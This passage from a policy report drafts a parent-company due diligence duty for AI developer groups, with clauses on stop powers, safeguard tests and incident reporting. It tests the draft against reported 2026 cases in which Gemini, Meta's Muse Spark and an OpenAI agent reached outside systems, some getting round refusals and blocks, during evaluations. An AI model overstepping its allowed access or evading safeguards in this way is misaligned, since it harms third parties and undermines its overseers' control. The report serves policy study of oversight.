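A parent company usually leaves a subsidiary by selling it. Mieszkowska cites the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, which planned to sell its Myanmar subsidiary. Campaigners complained that the buyer had alleged links to groups accused of wrongdoing and that the sale would make human rights violations worse. An AI parent could do similar damage by selling a subsidiary together with its users' data. The duty to consider the effects of leaving is therefore worth copying, although the directive applies it to business partners and not to the sale of a subsidiary.

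### Whether the older laws changed what companies do

Supporters of the French and German laws also have limited evidence. taz reports that BAFA has judged the LkSG's record positively and that most companies have begun to carry out their duties. Human rights organisations told the newspaper that the Act had brought some companies into talks with trade unions for the first time. Germanwatch and Misereor found that the debate about weakening the Act slowed companies' work, which also suggests that the law had been influencing them.

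BAFA enforces the law it was assessing, and the other organisations had campaigned for the law. None of them compared companies under the Act with similar companies outside it, or measured whether workers earned more or had fewer accidents. There is more concrete evidence from individual cases, such as the striking lorry drivers who received their wages after BAFA intervened, and La Poste, which improved its vigilance plan every year while a union was suing it. But a few cases can't show how the other 5,000 companies behaved.

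So neither side had good evidence. That is a reason to measure the German law's effects before exempting 97% of the companies it covers, especially as Germany could have compared companies above and below its thresholds. An AI law should require the supervisory authority to collect such data from the first year, including what each group spends and how many dangerous faults its checks uncover, so that the authority can answer claims about cost with figures.

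### Which pressures would return with an AI duty

Fear of foreign rivals would come up again with an AI duty, and would probably be stronger. A clothing company that falls a year behind its competitors may lose some sales, but many people in government regard AI as a contest between countries. The largest developers are American, and the Turnberry deal shows that the US government is willing to raise due diligence laws in trade negotiations. A European duty on the parent companies of AI developers would be an easy target because it would single out several of the biggest American companies by name, or nearly so. Applying the same duty to every developer that sells in the EU would partly answer the argument about competition, but it would also provoke the US government.

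The delay before application would be even more damaging. The CSDDD gave companies three years to prepare, and the EU has extended this to five. During that time companies could predict high costs before any worker could point to a benefit. The Commission used the approaching deadlines as its reason to act urgently. An AI duty with a five-year delay would give opponents the same opportunity, and the models it was written for would be obsolete before it applied. The basic tasks, such as finding out which models each subsidiary is training and who can stop the training, need no more than a few months' preparation.

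Applying duties early does not fully protect them, since the LkSG had been in force for more than two years when the German coalition decided to weaken it. But the government has needed a new law to remove the duties, and the Bundestag had still not passed the first bill a year after the cabinet adopted it.

Costs passed to small firms would be a smaller problem in AI, because the invented group might have a few dozen important suppliers rather than thousands. But a data-labelling or testing firm with 60 employees could still face expensive demands, and a developer might use its contracts to shift the work of monitoring misuse onto small companies that build products with its model. A drafter can prevent much of this by making the parent pay for any test or audit it requires from a small firm.

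Some causes of the retreat would have little equivalent for an AI law. The LkSG covers about 5,200 companies, each a potential opponent of the law and most not well known for harming anyone, whereas an AI duty might cover ten. The Commission also put the CSDDD into one package with sustainability reporting and climate plans, which had critics of their own. An AI law that dealt only with the safety of a group's models and the people they affect would be harder to attack in this way, if legislators kept other subjects out of it.

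The CSDDD may offer another opportunity, because the Commission must report by 26 July 2031 on whether to restore the original thresholds and whether to introduce a special approach for high-risk sectors. Its 2022 draft set lower thresholds for such sectors, but AI was not one of them. If legislators added AI development as a high-risk sector in 2031, the directive could cover a European group like the invented one without bringing back thousands of other companies.

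## Drafting a parent duty for AI groups and testing it on the incidents of 2026

The Commission does not have to report on the CSDDD's scope until July 2031, so a legislature that wants an AI duty sooner will have to write one itself. The eleven clauses below were drafted for this report and are not the text of any law or bill. Seven adapt the French, German and EU laws, and four are new. The figures in the clauses are starting points for negotiation.

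### Clauses adapted from the due diligence laws

| Choice | Draft clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who has the duty | The parent is the person or body that ultimately controls a group. It has the duties below if the group develops general-purpose AI models and, in the last financial year, earned over €500m from AI or spent over €500m on AI research and computing. The parent must have its seat here, or the group must have customers here. | Headcount misses AI developers, and a spending test covers a group before it sells anything. |
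| 2. Which entities count | The parent answers for every company in which it holds most of the votes, can appoint most of the board or could exercise a dominant influence, alone or jointly with others. Within seven days of buying a company, it must find out which models that company is training and who can stop the training. | A parent should gain nothing by keeping its distance from a dangerous subsidiary or selling half of it. |
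| 3. Which harms | The duty covers serious harm to people's rights, health, safety or property, and to the environment. Fines for inadequate precautions apply only to five events: mass injury, a major cyberattack, theft of a model, loss of the ability to stop or correct a model, and a model's entry into an outside computer system without permission. | An open clause covers harms that nobody predicted, while a short list tells companies what they can be fined for. |
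| 4. Which partners | The parent must examine suppliers, contractors and testers whose work affects the safety of a model, or whose staff face serious harm. It must pay for any test it demands from a small firm. It must also guard against foreseeable use and misuse by customers. | A tester's mistake can do as much damage as a subsidiary's. |
| 5. The plan | The parent must publish and carry out a plan that gives the cause of each serious risk, its severity before precautions, the measures against it and the person responsible. The parent must be able to prove that it carried out each measure. | An inspector can then check whether the measures fit the risks. |
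| 6. Supervision | An authority that takes no instructions from ministers on individual cases checks every group at least once a year. It can order the parent to stop a run or produce a subsidiary's records, and can fine it up to 5% of group turnover. A fixed levy on the groups pays for this. | A German ministry told BAFA to stop using powers that the Bundestag had not repealed. |
| 7. Liability | The parent must compensate anyone who suffers harm because of its breach, wherever the harm occurs. After a serious breach, the court presumes that the breach caused any harm of the kind the duty exists to prevent, unless the parent proves otherwise. | Victims rarely have the group's records, and even with an audit to rely on, most of the *Yves Rocher* claimants won nothing. |

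Clause 1 counts only revenue from AI. A drug company with €40bn in sales that refines a small model for its own chemists would have no duty. Alphabet's AI revenue would be hard to separate from its advertising revenue, but the spending test would cover Alphabet anyway. The invented group would have the duty if at least €500m of its €2.4bn turnover came from AI.

The words "person or body" cover founders, foundations and trusts. A foundation without technical staff could delegate the work to the highest company below it, but it would still be responsible for how it used its power over that company's board. A full statute would also need rules on standing, settlements and the sale of a subsidiary.

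### Clauses for fast, irreversible harm

Legislators designed the supply chain laws for harm that usually builds up over months or years. A company that finds an unsafe factory can agree on a timetable for repairs. An AI model may do damage in minutes, and no court order can recall a copy that has reached a stranger's computer. The next four clauses deal with both problems.

| Addition | Draft clause | Reason |
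|---|---|---|
| 8. Checks before training and internal use | Before a group company trains or tests a model in a new kind of environment, or any part of the group starts using a new model, the parent's own staff must test the safeguards and record the results. The parent must notify the authority 14 days before any run that it expects to produce a more capable model than the group already has. | A yearly review could come after the harm. |
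| 9. Power to stop | The parent must have the legal right and the technical means to stop any run in the group within an hour, and must test them twice a year. The subsidiary's staff may stop a run without permission, but only the parent may approve a restart. | A parent that must telephone a foreign landlord has no real control. |
| 10. Incident reports | The group must review its models' outside connections every seven days. Within 72 hours of learning that a model has entered an outside system or escaped control, it must tell the authority and the system's owner. A contractor must tell the group within 24 hours. | The owner can't repair a weakness that it doesn't know about. |
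| 11. Secret information | The group may not withhold information from the authority as a trade secret. Public versions may omit trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The authority must publish a summary of each incident within 60 days. | Inspectors need details that would be dangerous in public. |

Clause 8 requires a check for each kind of environment, because checking each run would be impossible. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's review of past incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

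The right test depends on whether the model is supposed to have internet access. If it isn't supposed to, the parent's engineers should try to reach the internet from inside the environment. If it is, they should give the model tasks that it can complete only by ignoring a refusal, and count how often it does. Suppose it tries to get round a website's refusal in 3 of 2,000 trials. Even that low rate, 0.15%, implies about 1,500 attempts in a million real tasks.

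To comply with clause 9, the parent needs a right to stop the run, written into both the subsidiary's articles and the contract with the data centre. It also needs automatic alarms, because an hour may be too long. The cost of false alarms seems reasonable, though developers will object that they interrupt expensive work for nothing. One false alarm a month, each wasting €200,000 of computing, would cost the invented group €2.4m a year, or 0.1% of its turnover.

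A 72-hour deadline is short, but OpenAI has shown it can meet one. It told a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that it now monitors models live during tests and had taken no more than 48 hours to alert the government of New South Wales to a breach, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Searching old records is much more expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents.

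The 60-day limit in clause 11 gives a system's owner time to repair a weakness before the public learns of it. It also prevents a company and a government from agreeing to keep an incident quiet indefinitely. The authority could extend the limit only for technical details of a weakness the owner had not yet repaired.

### When a ban or a licence would work better

Due diligence requires reasonable effort, so it is a poor rule for conduct that no precaution can make acceptable, such as deliberately training a model to help outsiders build biological weapons. If a legislature relied only on due diligence, a developer that did this could argue that its risk map was thorough and its safeguards were sensible. Under a ban, the authority would have to prove only that the developer had deliberately trained such a model.

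A ban must describe the forbidden conduct precisely, so it works badly for dangers that nobody has yet identified. It would also be too blunt for most training runs, which may be useful and safe with proper barriers. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, a licence would often be better. The developer would have to convince the authority that a run was safe before starting it, much as a nuclear plant operator must before switching on a reactor.

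Under clause 8, a run can begin on the fifteenth day after notification even if nobody at the authority has read the file, whereas a licence requirement would block the run until the authority approved it. A licence is therefore safer when the authority is weak or short of staff, but it also lets a slow authority hold up harmless work.

The licensing workload need not be excessive. If ten groups each applied for four licences a year and each application took five specialists three weeks, the reviews would take 600 specialist-weeks a year. An authority with 40 specialists, each working 45 weeks a year, would have 1,800. A legislature could start with notification and require a licence once a group's own tests show that a model could give serious help with a mass-casualty attack or resist its developer's attempts to stop it.

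A licence might also make developers less careful after approval. They could treat it as proof that they had done enough, and a court might agree. The law should state that a licence does not end the duty of due diligence and is no defence to a claim for damages.

### Breaches during a contractor's tests

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies while Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm, was testing the model's hacking skills. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one task involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the model had internet access it should not have had. Google said that Gemini stopped in each case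 before doing further damage.

Meta had a similar incident. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported in August that a configuration error by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's system. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed breaches in tests with Irregular.

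Clause 4 would have required Google and Meta to examine whether Irregular could run such tests safely. Clause 8 would have required their own staff to check for an internet connection before the first test. That fairly simple check might have prevented all these breaches. But Gold's unnamed source called the fault rare, and it may have appeared only in some setups, so an engineer who checked only some of the environments could have missed it.

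Clause 10 would probably have made more difference. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, about two months after the Gemini breaches. If Google had received the connection records and reviewed them every week, it might have found the breaches by early June. The other developers could then have checked their own tests with Irregular before summer. Anthropic found its three cases by going through 141,006 test runs, so reviewing the records can uncover such breaches.

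Google said it did not need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. A spokesperson said it had notified authorities, but the public learned of the breaches only in September, from the Wall Street Journal. Under the draft, Google would have had to tell the three companies and the authority even though Gemini stopped by itself, and the authority would have published a summary.

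The draft would have missed the danger of several developers relying on one contractor. Each parent would have checked Irregular separately, and none would have known what the others found. The authority could inspect such a contractor once and share the results, but the draft gives it power over parents, not contractors. A licence for firms that test dangerous capabilities would be simpler. Irregular has said it is preparing a paper on how to run these tests safely, which could help an authority write the licence conditions.

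### An agent on an Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

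OpenAI gave notice much later than it should have. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but accepted that it should have given notice sooner with partial information.

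The next table compares the actual dates with the latest dates that clause 10 would have allowed. It assumes that a weekly review would have found the breach and that the government would again have taken five days to act after receiving notice.

| Step | Actual date | Date under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | 18 June |
| OpenAI knows | By 12 August | 25 June |
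| The government receives notice | 10 September | 28 June |
| The government takes the portal offline | 15 September | 3 July |

The weakness would have stayed open for 15 days after the breach instead of 89. Even if OpenAI had not learned of the breach until August, the notice would have come 26 days earlier under the 72-hour deadline. California's incident rule would probably not have helped, because nobody was hurt.

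The draft might not have prevented the breach. The agent had permission to use the internet, so a check for an unwanted connection would have found nothing wrong. The second kind of test under clause 8, with tasks designed to lead the model to ignore a refusal, might have exposed the problem. Albanese said the agent had met blocks and found a way round them. But a model can pass every trial and still find a new way round a refusal later.

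The Australian government also lost time after receiving the notice. Officials did not read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days. A duty on the parent cannot prevent delays within a government, so the authority that receives a report should warn a contact point in the affected country that is staffed day and night.

It would also need a way to sort the reports by urgency. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Most of these incidents may be minor, but the authority could overlook a dangerous one among them.

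Clause 7 would have added very little here. The government's main loss was probably the cost of investigating, and no patient could claim for a record that the agent had not opened. The incident supports inspection and fast reporting but offers little support for damages. Australia is considering mandatory incident reports, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome them. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

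### Faults in the developers' own operations

These incidents weaken the case for a duty aimed at subsidiaries. OpenAI's agent got around the Medicare portal's blocks while OpenAI was evaluating the model, and Meta's model went wrong while a contractor was testing it for Meta. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, but according to the accounts of the Gemini breaches, the test environment was at fault, not Alphabet's supervision of Google. None of these incidents involved a remote laboratory ignoring its parent's instructions, as the Gulf subsidiary does in the hypothetical examples.

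A law that applied clauses 4, 5, 8 and 10 directly to each developer would have covered all these incidents without any rule about corporate groups. A legislature that can pass only part of the draft should therefore begin with those clauses. The Irregular cases support the rule on partners, since a contractor's mistake led to the breaches. Clause 2 is mainly a precaution against groups avoiding a developer's duties by moving risky work to a separate company, and the incidents of 2026 provide no evidence that groups are doing this.

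### A treaty clause based on territory

If only one country passed such a law, a group could avoid some of it by moving its parent. A treaty could reduce that danger by obliging states to adopt the same duty. It would leave the technical details to national law and might read as follows:

1. Each State Party shall require every parent with its seat or main place of business in its territory to carry out the duties in clauses 1 to 11, for all the companies it controls and wherever they operate.
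2. Each State Party shall require the same of a parent based in a state outside the treaty, if the group sells AI services to customers in the State Party's territory.
3. The courts of the state where the parent has its seat shall hear claims for harm caused by a breach, wherever the harm occurred.
4. A State Party that receives an incident report shall warn any affected state within 24 hours.
5. A State Party in whose territory a group trains models shall allow the subsidiary to send safety records to the parent. If national security prevents this, it shall admit inspectors whom both governments accept.

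The first paragraph relies on the parent's presence in the state's territory. France could give orders to a parent in Paris about its Gulf subsidiary without sending officials to the Gulf, as it already requires French companies to examine their foreign subsidiaries. The Gulf state would keep authority over what happens in its territory, and the fifth paragraph calls for its cooperation.

Under the second paragraph, one foreign parent could face thirty supervisors. The treaty should let the parent write a single plan and deal with one lead authority, perhaps in the country where the group has the most customers. The other states would keep the power to act in an emergency.

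### The UN draft and the Council of Europe convention

States have been negotiating a UN treaty on business and human rights since 2014. The latest full text is the UN Human Rights Council working group's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2023). The chair later proposed 13 changes to Articles 4 to 11, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. CIDSE (2025), an alliance of Catholic development organisations, points out that these proposals do not replace the 2023 text.

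The working group held its twelfth session from 12 to 16 October 2026, according to the dates in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*. According to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, it agreed only on a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027. A month later, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, again called for a binding treaty. ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026) reports that he cited OECD figures that about 70% of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct but only 10% promise to remedy the harm they cause.

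The chair's proposals are close to the AI treaty clause in some places and much weaker in others. FIDH's *Analysis of the Chair-Rapporteur’s proposed reformulations of selected provisions* (2026) suggests that Article 6.1 should make states regulate all companies in their territory or jurisdiction, "whether those activities are carried out domestically or abroad". FIDH, an international federation of human rights organisations, also criticises three of the proposals on liability and courts:

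- Article 8.1 would link liability to a company's "own actions or omissions". FIDH fears that courts would read this as requiring direct causation and let off a company that contributed to the harm or failed to do due diligence.
- Article 8.2 would replace "shall" with "may", giving states more freedom over liability than FIDH thinks they need.
- Article 9.1 would give jurisdiction to the courts of the place where the abuse occurred. FIDH wants to add the place where a company failed to prevent it.

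Under the last change, a French court could hear the Brazilian hospital's claim if the parent in Paris failed to check the Gulf subsidiary, because the failure to prevent the harm would have occurred in Paris. taz reports that states still disagree on whether victims may sue in the country where a group has its headquarters.

They also disagree about which companies the treaty should cover. China, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and several others want it to cover only transnational companies, while the EU, the United Kingdom and Brazil want it to cover all companies. The wider scope is better for AI, because a developer with staff, owners and customers in only one country can still train a model that attacks a hospital in another. South Africa does have good reasons to want the narrower scope, since foreign mining companies have taken profits out of the country and left pollution behind.

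Another dispute is whether investor protections should prevail over the treaty when the two conflict. The same conflict could arise with AI if a state closed a foreign-owned data centre to stop a dangerous run and the owner demanded compensation under an investment agreement. An AI treaty should rule out such compensation when the state acted on reasonable evidence.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature in September 2024. By the Council's count, the convention has 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

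The convention mainly covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each state choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records that Ukraine chose the second. Article 3 also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The breach of the Medicare portal might meet that condition, but a state could argue that reading aggregate statistics harmed nobody's rights.

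| | AI treaty clause | UN draft | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large AI groups | In dispute | Each state chooses how to deal with companies |
| Duty on parents for their subsidiaries | Yes | Due diligence by businesses, with details still in negotiation | No specific duty |
| Training and tests before release | Yes | Only through the general duty | Mostly excluded |
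| Claims in the parent's home country | Yes | In dispute | No rule |
| Status | Invented | New draft due in February 2027 | One ratification out of five needed |

Neither treaty could easily include the AI clause as it stands. The UN negotiators have spent twelve years on general rules and would probably not welcome a technical annex on training runs. The Council of Europe convention covers a more suitable subject and has more flexible procedures, and a protocol could add a duty on parents for the states that wanted one. Article 16 already requires states to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and a protocol could extend that assessment to training.

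### If the United States stays out

taz reports that the United States has left the UN negotiations. The EU attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate. Suppose every other important state adopted the AI treaty clause and the United States did not.

The second paragraph would still apply to a large American developer with customers abroad. If a developer has $70bn in annual revenue and earns 30% of it, or $21bn, in states that have joined, a full compliance programme might cost 1% of its total revenue, or $700m a year. It would probably comply to keep its foreign customers. A fine of 5% of group turnover would be $3.5bn, which the participating states could collect, at least in part, from its local assets and customers' payments.

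Negotiators of a UN tax treaty are relying on similar reasoning. The United States left those talks in February 2025, and all the other UN members carried on. In Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, the campaign network's tax coordinator argues that American companies will have to follow other countries' rules as long as they want to do business there. That is plausible for taxes on foreign sales but less reassuring for AI safety, because the dangerous activity may take place in a Texas data centre that no foreign inspector can enter.

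The participating states could order the American parent to stop a run, but they could not make it obey before the harm occurred. Their last resort would be to suspend its sales. García Esteban describes a precedent in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which allows a country to suspend tariff benefits for a single factory that denies its workers freedom of association. A similar rule for AI could exclude one developer without punishing every American company. The US government might still retaliate with tariffs, and a small country would struggle to resist alone.

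A European parent with an American subsidiary would be easier to supervise. The parent's home state could order it to stop a run in Texas, even if the United States had not joined. American law might prevent the subsidiary from exporting some records, but the parent could still refuse to pay for the computing.

A European group that moved its parent to the United States would still owe the duty as long as it kept its European customers. But victims could lose their guaranteed access to a court in the parent's home country, because the third paragraph binds only states that have joined the treaty. The treaty could limit this loss by letting courts hear the claim in any participating state that has a large share of the group's customers.

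The treaty would have almost no power over an American developer that sold only at home or had not yet sold anything. Such a company could spend billions on training with no foreign customers to lose. If its model escaped and damaged the Brazilian hospital, the hospital would have to sue in the United States under ordinary law. Other countries could try to restrict the company's supply of chips or ask the US government to exchange incident reports, but neither step would give their authorities the right to check the model before training began.
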